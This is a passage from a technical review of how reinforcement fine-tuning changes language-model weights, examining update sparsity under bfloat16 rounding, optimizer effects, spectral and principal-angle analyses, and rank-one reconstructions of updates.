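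The learning rate has the largest effect on how many weights change per step. In these runs, it rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps, while the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. That share then rose to between 99% and 99.5% as Adam's running averages settled. Separate runs at higher learning rates also changed more weights per step, but training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The learning rates at which reinforcement fine-tuning is stable thus happen to be low enough that most updates in a single step don't change the rounded weights.

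The age of the training answers had little effect on sparsity. When the models trained on answers they had written up to 31 steps earlier, at least 98.5% of weights still stayed the same per step. This is only weak evidence against in-distribution data as the cause of sparsity, because a model changes so little in 31 steps that its old answers are still close to what it would write now.

These per-step figures are not comparable with the counts by Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that 5% to 30% of weights had changed by the end of training in most of their models, because changes accumulate over steps. If each step changed an independently chosen random 1% of the weights, about 27% would differ after 32 steps and 98% after 400. Miahi and Belilovsky found that less than 3% differed after 32 steps, so many of the changes must fall on the same weights repeatedly or reverse earlier changes.

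How far a weight moves over a whole run depends heavily on whether its steps point the same way. Suppose a weight near 0.02 takes 400 steps of 3 × 10⁻⁶. If all the steps point the same way, it moves by 0.0012, or about ten spacings. If their directions are random, it typically ends up about 0.00006 from its starting point, almost exactly the distance needed to change its stored value. About 31% of such weights would end the run with a new stored value. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only about 0.2% would. This simplified calculation illustrates how a threefold change in learning rate can turn a fairly dense update into a very sparse one.

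### Recounting with a test suited to bfloat16

*The Path Not Taken* points out that a fixed tolerance, such as the 10⁻⁵ that Mukherjee and colleagues used, is unreliable for bfloat16, whose spacing varies with the size of the weight. For example, 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal under that tolerance, although they are 134 spacings apart. The paper instead counts two values as equal if they differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Different bfloat16 numbers are always further apart than that, so two stored weights count as equal only if they are identical.

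By this test, reinforcement fine-tuning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged in the public models the paper examined, and SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% unchanged. The difference is still large, but more than half the weights changed in several of the reinforcement-trained models. The two lowest figures, 36.3% and 38.4%, come from versions of ProRL, an unusually long training effort of more than 3,000 steps. In three other models trained from the same starting point, between 45.5% and 53.8% of weights were unchanged. Longer training may explain why the ProRL figures are lower, although the data and methods also varied.

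*Sparsity Curse*, which uses the fixed tolerance, measures two of the same public models. It finds 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR and 70.3% in DeepCoder, while *The Path Not Taken* finds 53.8% and 45.5%. The tolerance probably explains only part of this gap. Above about 0.002, adjacent bfloat16 values are more than 10⁻⁵ apart, so the fixed rule can miss changes only in smaller weights. Miahi and Belilovsky found that only 5% of the weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a related model, are smaller than 0.0016. The two teams may also have converted the model files differently, though this is a guess. If one side of a comparison were still in 32-bit numbers, the 0.1% rule would count some changes that rounding to bfloat16 would hide. The gap is a good reason not to treat any one percentage as exact.

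The sparsity ranges for SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning can also overlap. *Sparsity Curse* lists one SFT model, MiniMath, with 60.4% of its weights unchanged, and one reinforcement-trained model with 46.5%. They had different starting models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it does show that sparsity alone isn't enough to tell which method produced a model.

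Two experiments changed how much rounding affected the updates. *The Path Not Taken* raised the learning rate so that more steps would be large enough to register, and reports that the sparsity largely disappeared, but gives no figures. Shenfeld and colleagues instead used 32-bit numbers throughout training. According to *The Path Not Taken* and Miahi and Belilovsky, the sparsity then vanished or nearly did, while task performance did not improve. Reinforcement fine-tuning therefore doesn't need a sparse update to work, and without the rounding it makes small changes to almost all the weights.

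### Whether the hidden changes matter

The hidden changes have no effect on a model that runs in bfloat16, because the stored weights are identical with or without them. Everything such a model gained in training must come from the weights whose stored values did change. In that sense the sparsity is real, and it has practical uses. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed values from the computer that trained a 7-billion-weight model to the ones that ran it. This cut each transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes, and the receiving computers still reconstructed the model exactly.

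But the same changes can have a large effect in the 32-bit copy. Suppose a neuron again reads 1,024 numbers, each 1 or −1, this time through weights near 0.02, and training moves every weight by 3 × 10⁻⁶ per step in whichever direction raises the neuron's total input. After 20 steps, the total has risen by about 0.06 in the 32-bit copy and not at all in the rounded copy. At step 21, all the rounded weights jump at once and raise their total by 0.125, about twice the increase in the 32-bit copy.

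*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measured how much of a change in behaviour rounding can hide. It trained Qwen3-1.7B on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. On 64 puzzles, a single step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised the accuracy of a 32-bit model from 17% to 84%. The copy rounded to bfloat16 scored 19% and stayed there for three successive steps.

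The difference is far too large to be chance, even with only 64 puzzles, but one step probably didn't teach the model logic. A small shift in something simple, such as the format or length of the answers, could have let it use an ability it already had. The jump also seems larger than usual, because in a longer run that avoided the systematic loss of small steps, the model needed about 20 steps to reach 79% on new puzzles. Even so, the experiment shows that a change too small for bfloat16 can still affect behaviour.

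Over longer runs, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed at each step, and Gao and Gao estimate that the copy that generates the answers lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy. They address this with stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. After a single update of 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.02 has about a 0.8% chance of moving to the next stored value. Individual weights then move too far or not at all, but these errors largely cancel across a network with more than a billion weights.

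After 9 training steps, accuracy on new knights-and-knaves puzzles had risen from 12% to 15% with ordinary rounding and to 51% with stochastic rounding. After 19 steps, it was 22% with ordinary rounding and 79% with stochastic rounding. Stochastic rounding worked only if training also computed its gradients on the randomly rounded copy, and some runs without this change collapsed. Across 25 matched pairs of runs on various tasks and models, the two changes together finished more than one point ahead in 18, roughly level in six and behind in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points.

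The changes hidden by rounding can also make the model worse. Gao and Gao found that with ordinary rounding, the 32-bit master copy can score 12 to 50 points lower than its own rounded version. A likely reason is that the master copy isn't used to generate answers during training, so the rewards don't reflect its mistakes. Two sets of weights that round to the same values can therefore behave very differently before rounding, and either may be better.

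Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence consistently tracked forgetting, but sparsity did not. This weighs against the suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities because it updates fewer weights.

They tested the role of KL divergence further with their small image classifier, which had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many sets of labels were equally valid. They worked out which set required the smallest KL divergence from the base model, and a model trained on it with SFT forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement training. What the model learns to output therefore seems to matter more for forgetting than the training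 method or the number of weights it changes.

### Sparser updates with a simpler optimizer

Updates can be far sparser than Adam's with little or no loss of performance. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, replaced AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, which moves each weight by its gradient times the learning rate. SGD has a reputation for training language models badly. In reinforcement fine-tuning with verifiable rewards it did about as well as AdamW:

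| Model and task | AdamW score (%) | SGD score (%) | Changed by AdamW (%) | Changed by SGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 55.6 | 55.8 | 8.7 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 46.0 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 500 steps on varied puzzles | 57.1 | 56.5 | 13.3 | 0.16 |

The scores are averages over six reasoning benchmarks. With longer answers allowed, the smaller mathematics model scored slightly lower under SGD, 56.8% against 58.2%. On programming tasks SGD led by more than eight points. SGD changed as many as 0.46% of the weights in some runs, though the paper's headline figure is its best case, fewer than 0.02%. These counts use the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵, so they may miss changes to very small weights. The score tables omit the starting models, so it is hard to judge how much either optimizer improved them.

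Mukherjee and colleagues trace the difference to Adam's division by the typical gradient size, which enlarges small steps that rounding would otherwise hide. RMSProp, which has the division but no running average of gradients, changed about 14% of the weights in the mathematics runs. SGD with a running average but no division changed no more weights than plain SGD. They had to set SGD's learning rate to about 0.1, compared with 10⁻⁶ for AdamW, so learning rates are comparable only between runs with the same optimizer.

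SGD's updates also had a lower effective rank. In Qwen3-8B, about 26% of the possible directions held 99% of the update's energy, against 88% for AdamW. Some of this follows from the sparsity, since 0.01% of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix is about 1,700 entries, which can span at most 41% of the directions.

If two optimizers can reach similar scores while one changes several hundred times as many weights as the other, the number of changed weights doesn't measure how much change a task requires. In a model trained with Adam, that number depends on the optimizer and its settings as well as on what the model had to learn.

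### Why different runs change the same weights

*The Path Not Taken* agrees that rounding makes updates look sparse, and includes it as the last stage of its three-part account of reinforcement fine-tuning, the Three-Gate Theory. But it argues rounding can't be the whole explanation. The master weights are stored as 32-bit numbers, so small steps in a consistent direction add up and eventually change the rounded copy. Separate runs also often change the same weights, which limited precision alone doesn't obviously explain.

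The paper compares five models trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. For each pair of runs, it measures overlap as the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the seven weight matrices of one layer, the average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60. If every weight in a matrix were equally likely to change, it would have been between 0.37 and 0.47.

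This chance level, like those in the earlier comparisons, does not account for the tendency of small weights to change more often, which *The Path Not Taken* also finds. Rounding would produce that tendency even if each run pushed the weights in random directions, because a smaller update is enough to change the rounded value of a small weight.

A rough calculation suggests that this effect could be large. Suppose the weights of a matrix follow a bell curve centred on zero, each run moves every weight by a random amount drawn from another bell curve, and a change registers only if it exceeds a fixed fraction of the weight's size. If each of two runs changes 60% of the weights, the expected overlap is about 0.55. For the attention query matrix, which changed at about that rate, the measured overlap was 0.58 and the paper's chance level was 0.43. Weight size could thus account for most of the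 overlap above chance, though this is an inference from a simplified model. None of these studies reports a direct test, which would compare the overlap only among weights of similar size.

This explanation would also fit the finding in *Sparsity Curse* that the updates of two reinforcement-trained models are nearly at right angles. If a weight's size largely determines whether a change to it registers, while the data and chance determine the direction of the change, separate runs would change many of the same weights, but not in the same way.

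Weight size alone may not explain where the changes occur. *The Path Not Taken* finds that changes cluster in whole rows of some attention matrices and whole columns of others. In one run, the rows and columns that stood out after 240 steps still stood out after 1,200. Weight size could explain this pattern only if the small weights cluster in the same rows and columns, which is possible but untested.

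The paper also describes training Qwen3-4B-Base after rotating or reordering parts of the attention matrices in two layers, in a way that left the model's outputs the same. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those layers and stayed high in the others. The paper concludes that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the updates. But rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small, and reordering it moves the small entries, so the simpler explanation also predicts the drop in overlap.

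### Comparing SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning at equal learning rates

SFT's denser updates may still be partly due to higher learning rates. The fairest comparison in *The Path Not Taken* is between two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base to similar accuracy in mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement fine-tuning left 68.3% unchanged, but the learning rates may have differed. None of these studies compares the number of changed weights in SFT and reinforcement runs that use the same rate.

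Some indirect evidence suggests that a contrast would remain. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on programming tasks with SFT and with reinforcement fine-tuning, both using AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At step 50 they compared the current gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT, so the two pointed in almost the same direction, but −0.007 in reinforcement fine-tuning, so they were nearly perpendicular.

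If those figures are typical, SFT's small steps add up, while those of reinforcement fine-tuning mostly cancel. At this learning rate, a weight near 0.02 would show a change after about 62 steps in the same direction, but probably not even after 400 steps in random directions. SFT would then produce a denser update at the same learning rate because its gradients are more consistent. However, the measurement covers only one step of each run, and 0.997 is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate would also require a low rate, since reinforcement fine-tuning tends to become unstable at the rates common in SFT.

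## Where updates fall relative to the main directions of the weights

A weight matrix acts much more strongly in some directions than in others, so two updates of the same size can affect it very differently. Counting the changed weights doesn't capture this difference. Several teams have found that SFT disturbs a matrix's main directions far more than reinforcement fine-tuning does. One explanation is that the pretrained weights steer reinforcement updates away from those directions. Another is that reinforcement updates have no particular relation to those directions, and that SFT is the unusual case.

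### Singular values and principal angles

A weight matrix W turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into a sum of simple steps:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each step measures how far the input extends along an input direction v, multiplies that by a singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along an output direction u. The input directions are mutually perpendicular, and so are the output directions. The steps with the largest singular values give the principal directions, and the list of all singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

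An update can change a weight matrix's singular values, turn its singular directions, or do both. In a 2 by 2 matrix with 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.1 to the 10 raises the largest singular value to 10.1 and leaves the directions unchanged. Adding 0.1 to the top right entry of the original matrix turns the main input direction by about 0.6 degrees but raises the largest singular value by only 0.0005.

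For large matrices, researchers usually compare the space spanned by the top k directions before and after training. The principal angles between the two spaces are all zero if the spaces coincide, even if the directions inside them have mixed. An angle of 90 degrees means that some direction in one space is at right angles to every direction in the other. If the columns of U₀ and U₊ are the top k output directions before and after training, the cosines of the principal angles between the output spaces are the singular values of U₀ᵀU₊. Spectral drift is the norm of the change in the singular values divided by the norm of the original singular values. Larger updates tend to increase both the angles and the drift, whatever the direction of the update.

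### The Three-Gate Theory

*The Path Not Taken* uses three stages, which it calls gates, to explain where reinforcement updates fall. The first limits the size of each step, the second determines where the step goes, and the third determines which changes survive rounding.

Gate I is a bound on how far one step moves the model's outputs. The proof imagines an improved target model, which reweights a reference model's answers by reward in the same way as in the derivation of DPO. If a training step fits the model to that target as well as possible, and the step is small, the KL divergence between the new and old models is at most about the divergence between the target and the old model. A second result turns a bound on outputs into a bound on weights. If a step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, its norm is at most about

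$$\sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where μ is the smallest curvature, meaning the least sensitivity of the output probabilities to a weight change of fixed size, among the directions the step uses.

Both proofs assume smooth output probabilities, a small enough step and a positive μ. They also describe an idealised fit to a target, whereas real training takes an Adam step along a noisy gradient. For training without a KL penalty, the paper relies on clipping, a rule that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio. Its proof assumes that clipping keeps every ratio within the limit, but clipping doesn't guarantee this in practice. The bound covers only a single step, and in a run without the penalty, the measured divergence from the starting model rose steadily. The weight bound applies equally to an SFT step that changes the outputs by the same amount, so it is not specific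 to reinforcement fine-tuning.

Gate II contains the theory's main claim, that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers these small steps away from the principal directions and towards directions of low curvature. The proved part consists of standard results about small changes to matrices. No singular value can change by more than the update's own largest singular value, ‖ΔW‖₂. The principal angles obey

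$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

These results hold for any small update, including a random one. They show that a small update can't change the singular values much, but they aren't evidence that anything steers the update toward particular directions. The bound on angles can also be too loose to be useful. If 4,000 singular values are evenly spaced between 0 and 40, neighbouring values differ by about 0.01. For an update whose largest singular value is 0.1, the bound on the sine of the angle is then 10, which rules nothing out because a sine can't exceed 1.

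The steering is a conjecture. Measuring curvature would take too much computation in models that generate long answers, so the paper tests the idea with a substitute described below. Gate III is the effect of bfloat16 rounding.

### Which weights change visibly

The paper's five reinforcement runs from one 1.5-billion-weight model changed many of the same weights, which is the first evidence for steering. The overlap exceeded chance by the most in the attention output matrix, where it was 0.55, compared with 0.37 expected by chance.

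The shared changes form stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the attention output matrix. Each of these rows and columns corresponds to one coordinate inside an attention head, so the stripes mean that training visibly changes some coordinates more than others. The stripes are much weaker along the columns of the query matrix and the rows of the output matrix. Similar stripes appear in reinforcement-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, so they are not limited to one model family.

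*The Path Not Taken* relates such patterns to the principal directions using "principal weights", a measure from earlier research on SFT. These are the weights at the positions where the matrix, rebuilt from only its top k directions, has its largest entries. The paper treats them as a proxy for high curvature because earlier experiments had shown that disturbing them sharply reduces reasoning performance. Reinforcement updates overlapped less with principal weights, and more with small weights, than chance would predict.

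*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same measurements on Qwen3-8B for SFT, reinforcement fine-tuning with verifiable rewards, and on-policy distillation, which relies on a teacher model's feedback. The smallest 30% of weights accounted for 73% of the visible changes in the reinforcement run, 54% in the distillation run and 32% in the SFT run.

The SFT figure is weak evidence about which weights SFT targets. SFT changed about 93% of the weights, so its overlap with any set containing 30% of them must be between about 25% and 32%. The reinforcement figure is informative, but rounding could also explain it. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding would make their changes harder to see. *The Path Not Taken* found that the overlap fell further after it removed small weights from the principal set. Rounding alone would produce this drop,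 because the remaining weights are larger. Comparing principal and non-principal weights of the same size would separate the two explanations, but neither paper reports this comparison.

### Training only selected weights

If reinforcement fine-tuning avoids principal weights, freezing them should do little harm. *The Path Not Taken* tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by SFT on a larger model's answers. Each mask was computed only from the model's weights before reinforcement fine-tuning. The scores are average accuracies over four mathematics tests.

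| Weights trained | Share of weights (%) | Score after 320 steps (%) | Score after 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50 | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74 | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The paper also tracked KL divergence from the starting model during training. The curve stayed closest to that of full training when updates were limited to the combined mask of non-principal or small weights. KL divergence rose slowly when only principal weights were trained, so the model's outputs were changing less.

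The ranking fits the theory, but the differences are small. At 500 steps the combined mask beat the random one by 1.5 points, and nearly all of that came from the 2024 AIME, a test of 30 problems. On two of the other three tests the random mask did as well or slightly better. The difference between the principal half of the weights and the other half is more consistent, with the principal half doing worse by about 1.5 points at both checkpoints. Rounding could again contribute, because it hides many updates to large weights. At 320 steps, the mask based on size alone did better than the combined mask, with fewer weights.

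### Rotating layers without changing their function

The second intervention changes the weights without changing the model's outputs. In an attention head, the value matrix produces a vector that the output matrix takes as input. The intervention multiplies the value matrix by a rotation R, which rotates this vector, and multiplies the output matrix by Rᵀ, which undoes the rotation because R Rᵀ is the identity. It also reorders the heads in the same way across all four attention matrices, which doesn't change the outputs either.

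*The Path Not Taken* applied both operations to layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base, and only the rotation to layer 25. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance only in those two layers. The paper calls this strong causal evidence that pretrained geometry is the source of the pattern. *Why RL Updates Look Sparse*, a 2025 conference abstract of the same work, calls it proof.

But the experiment compares positions in the matrix, and the intervention changes which weight each position holds. Adam updates each weight from that weight's own gradients, so reordering the heads should simply move each update to its weight's new position. The overlap would then fall regardless of what determines where updates go. Rotation mixes the coordinates within each head, and the stripes follow those coordinates. It also leaves the singular values of both matrices unchanged and rotates their singular directions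 along with the coordinates, so it preserves the geometry that Gate II describes. A more informative test would undo the rotation before comparing the updates. As it stands, the experiment shows that the pattern depends on the coordinates used to represent the weights, which both steering and rounding predict.

### Comparison with a random update

The spectral evidence avoids this problem because singular values and principal angles don't depend on the choice of coordinates. *The Path Not Taken* found that reinforcement fine-tuning left the singular values nearly identical and rotated the top directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. This held for a Qwen3-8B model trained first by SFT and then by reinforcement, and for two 14-billion-parameter models trained separately to similar mathematics scores. Shen and colleagues give approximate figures for a representative layer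 in their Qwen3-8B runs. The principal angles rose above 10 degrees after SFT, but were about 1 degree after distillation and below 0.5 degrees after reinforcement. Spectral drift was around 0.001 after SFT, 0.0001 after distillation and 0.00001 after reinforcement.

Because SFT updates are usually much larger, these figures don't show whether the two kinds of update also differ in direction. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, divides the change in singular values by the size of the whole update. It proves that the norm of this change equals the distance from the trained matrix to the nearest matrix with the original singular values. The ratio, called the relative spectral residual, is therefore the part of an update that no rotation of the directions can reproduce. It averaged about 2% for a reinforcement run of more than 3,000 steps on the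 same 1.5-billion-weight model, and about 32% for the SFT stage that produced that model. In a separate run on Qwen3-4B-Base, checked every 10 updates up to update 190, it stayed near 1.6%.

A random update would also give a residual of about 2%, so that figure alone doesn't show that fine-tuning specifically preserves the singular values. A matrix with 2,500 rows and columns has 6.25 million entries but only 2,500 singular values. To a first approximation, 1/2,500 of the squared size of a small random update therefore goes into changing the singular values, and the square root of 1/2,500 is 2%.

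Zhu and colleagues quantified this comparison. They calculated the share of an update's squared size that changes the singular values, then divided it by the share expected for an update in a random direction. A ratio well below 1 would mean that training avoids changing the singular values.

| Comparison | Reinforcement | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, range over matrix types | 1.02 to 1.35 | 89 to 1,364 |
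| 14B models from one base, range over matrix types | 1.4 to 3.2 | 117 to 4,810 |
| 14B models from one base, overall mean | 1.9 | 873 |

They conclude that reinforcement fine-tuning shows no strong suppression of spectral change relative to this random reference. This weakens Gate II, which predicts a preference for directions that preserve the spectrum. The result doesn't rule out a weaker form, in which updates avoid only the few strongest directions, because the measure counts all singular values equally. The difference from SFT remains very large because the SFT updates are far from random.

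### Whether the remaining spectral changes matter

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the small changes in singular values contribute to what a model learns. They restored the original singular values in the reinforcement-trained 1.5-billion-weight model while keeping its new directions, and most of the gain remained. The reverse swap, with the new singular values and the old directions, produced no comparable gain. The mild effect of the first swap is not surprising, since it undoes only about 2% to 3% of the update by size, but the result rules out the possibility that the gain depended on that small part.

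A stronger test fixed the singular values throughout training and let the optimizer change only the directions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 13.4% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. After 400 updates, it reached 29.4% with fixed singular values and 29.6% when the same method could also adjust them. The best ordinary AdamW run reached 28.2%. Training only the singular values helped little, though this leaves far fewer parameters to train.

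The directions, by contrast, have to change on both the input and the output side. Zhu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the update to a vision-language model trained through two reinforcement stages. When they kept the input and output spaces spanned by the top 90% of the original directions and allowed any changes within them, the best reconstruction missed a median of 87% of the update. It missed 45% when they kept only the output space and 42% when they kept only the input space. When they kept the singular values and let all directions turn, it missed 1.8%. The 87% is hard to interpret because these options differ greatly in how much freedom they allow and the first three have no random baseline. That figure is compatible with the small angles above, because an update that is tiny relative to the weights can consist almost entirely of slight turns.

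### Objective, data or step size

The 14-billion-weight comparison in *ISO* controls for the starting weights, but the two models had different data, objectives and optimizer settings. Shen and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for about 5,400 steps of SFT, and 10⁻⁶ for about 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Taking more and larger steps would produce larger angles and more drift even if the updates pointed in similar directions. But the number and size of steps alone can't explain the results of the comparison with random updates, which is adjusted for size.

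Weight decay might explain part of it. This common setting shrinks all weights slightly at every step, in proportion to the learning rate. Uniform shrinkage changes the singular values but leaves the singular vectors unchanged, so it would score extremely high on the measure Zhu and colleagues used. With the settings Shen and colleagues list, weight decay would have shrunk the weights by about 0.3% during SFT, the same order of magnitude as the drift they measured. But it can't explain everything, because it would normally affect all types of matrix equally, and in the 14-billion-weight SFT model, drift was about 1% in most types but about 40% in the attention output matrices.

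SFT doesn't always distort the spectrum. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained Llama and Qwen models on narrow reasoning tasks, such as combining four playing cards to make 24. The singular values stayed essentially constant in both SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning, while changes in performance on altered versions of the tasks tracked the rotation of the singular directions. An earlier draft by an overlapping team, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, reports nearly identical rotation angles for the two methods. Those angles start at 25 to 30 degrees, far above the half degree that Shen and colleagues found for reinforcement fine-tuning, so the two sets of measurements are probably not comparable. The stable singular values are still good evidence that the SFT objective alone doesn't cause the distortion.

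The source of the training answers also seems insufficient as an explanation. *The Path Not Taken* found nearly unchanged spectra in two Llama 3 8B models trained with DPO and SimPO, methods that usually learn from a fixed set of answers. When Shen and colleagues ran distillation on answers that the current model had not written, the stable rank of the update hardly changed. Mixing in the reinforcement signal did change the stable rank once the distillation signal became weak.

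The training signal appears to matter when the learning rate is equal. Distillation and reinforcement started from the same model and used the same mathematics prompts and learning rate. Distillation turned the main directions of the weights more and left only 52% of the weights unchanged, against 77% for reinforcement, even though it ran for about 300 steps instead of 1,000. Even this comparison isn't fully controlled, because the batch size was 64 answers for distillation and 512 for reinforcement.

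*Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026), a study of optimizers, derives that reinforcement gradients contain much less signal relative to noise than SFT gradients at the same batch size. SFT gives every token of an example answer the same fixed weight, whereas reinforcement weights each answer by a reward that varies from sample to sample. If noise makes up most of a reinforcement update's size, that would explain why the update looks random relative to the singular directions, as *ISO* found. None of these papers tests this inference. The update could still contain a small, consistent part that produces the useful change, which would fit Shiromani's finding that reinforcement updates change a model's outputs far more than random updates of equal size.

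## How few directions or parameters are enough

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement updates have nearly full rank. Other researchers describe the same kind of update as low-rank, or even as having a single direction that matters. Both can be true because a full-rank update can still have a few directions much stronger than the rest. A small update may be enough to produce the gain, ordinary training may find such an update, and the rest of the full update may be irrelevant, but each claim needs its own evidence.

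### One strong direction among many weak ones

A 101 by 101 update with one singular value equal to 10 and the other hundred equal to 1 has rank 101, the maximum. Its strongest direction contributes half of its squared Frobenius norm, so its stable rank is only 2.

Deleting the hundred weak directions would leave 71% of the update's norm. The update's output would stay the same for an input along the strongest input direction, but for an input at right angles to it, the output would fall from a vector as long as the input to zero. Whether the deletion matters therefore depends on the inputs the matrix receives, which neither measure of rank takes into account.

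### Keeping only the strongest direction

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested how much of the gain from reinforcement fine-tuning one direction per matrix can reproduce. They split each matrix's update into its singular directions, kept the strongest, and enlarged it until it had the norm of the whole update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) spells out the same rescaling, which simplifies to

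$$\Delta \hat{W}^{(1)} = \|\Delta W\|_F \; u_1 v_1^\top$$

where u₁ and v₁ are the strongest output and input directions and the double bars with an F give the norm of the full update. Adding this matrix to the base model's weights gives the rank-one model.

Cai and colleagues reduced the weight changes to rank one in models trained with five reinforcement methods. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion weights. Most started from pretrained models, but a few started from models that had already been through SFT or distillation. On average, the rank-one models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests.

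The 99.17% figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes whatever the base model could already do. One model had 76% of its final accuracy after a tenth of its training. If a base model starts at 75% of the final accuracy, reaching 99.17% still means recovering about 97% of the gain from training. A poker experiment avoids this problem because the model started with almost no skill. After 5% of training, it won 3% of its games of Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, against a Google model. By the end of training, it won 65%, and its rank-one version won 62%.

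A more serious complication is that the rank-one model rescales the update's strongest direction. In the reinforcement-trained model for which the paper gives figures, this direction had on average 19.3% of the update's norm, or about 4% of its squared norm, which corresponds to a stable rank of roughly 27. That is well above noise, since the strongest direction of a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 3% of the norm. But the rank-one model contains the direction at about five times its real strength. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, accuracy rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 times the full norm, which is between three and four times the direction's real strength. The strongest direction can therefore substitute well for the update when enlarged, but the other directions probably supply much of the effect in the trained model.

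They also compared training methods, using accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as a percentage of the fully trained model's.

| Training method | Average update norm | Strongest direction's share of norm (%) | Accuracy with one direction (%) | Accuracy with the strongest half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on a teacher's answers | 21.24 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
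| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5 | 56.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4 | 62.3 | 88.3 |
| Reinforcement (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3 | 100 | 100 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement updates are unusually low-rank and that SFT needs many more directions. However, accuracy in the table falls as the norm of the update rises, and it doesn't follow the strongest direction's share of that norm. The SFT result also looks more like damage than a missing improvement. In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured 71.2% on MATH-500 for the pretrained model from which the SFT run started. With one enlarged SFT direction added, the model scored at most 2.5%. The damage seems to have come from putting a norm of 10.75 in a single direction, whereas a norm of 0.01 is too small to do much harm. The comparison therefore can't show how many directions the gain from SFT needs.

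Several of the next strongest directions of a reinforcement update, tested one at a time, also improved reasoning considerably, though less than the strongest. The improvement may be easy to trigger, because the base model came close to the fully trained model's accuracy when it continued from the first 20 tokens of an answer by the rank-one model. The rank-one update mostly changed opening words such as "Alright" and words that mark turning points, such as "Wait". This fits the finding in *Sparse but Critical* that replacing a few dozen tokens per answer can recover the gain.

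### How linearly the strongest direction grows

Cai and colleagues also report that the strongest direction changes almost linearly during training. They saved each matrix's output direction u₁ at successive checkpoints and used partial least squares, a regression that finds the combination of a vector's entries most closely related to the outcome, to fit the model's accuracy to it. On average, the fit explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

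This is weak evidence of linear growth because the fitted line relates the direction to accuracy, not to the number of training steps. A close fit is also almost guaranteed when there are few checkpoints and each vector has thousands of entries. With 20 checkpoints and 4,096 entries, vectors of independent random noise would explain about 99.5% of the variance.

Cai and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 40% of training to extrapolate the final rank-one update. In a DAPO run, this raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.3% to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for full training. It closed two thirds of the gap to full training in a GRPO run and slightly less than half in an RLOO run. The extrapolation relied on test accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks, but scores also rose on the other five. The direction's growth thus seems regular enough to extrapolate, though not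 strictly linear. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) cites a later method, NExt, whose developers argue that the growth need not be linear and train a predictor for curved paths.

### Heavy-tailed spectra and sparsity

Zhang and colleagues found that the update from full reinforcement fine-tuning has a heavy-tailed spectrum, with a few large singular values and many small ones. To check whether sparsity alone could cause this, they compared dense and sparse random matrices and found that both had similar, fairly flat spectra. Setting entries to zero at random therefore doesn't create strong directions, so something else must concentrate the update.

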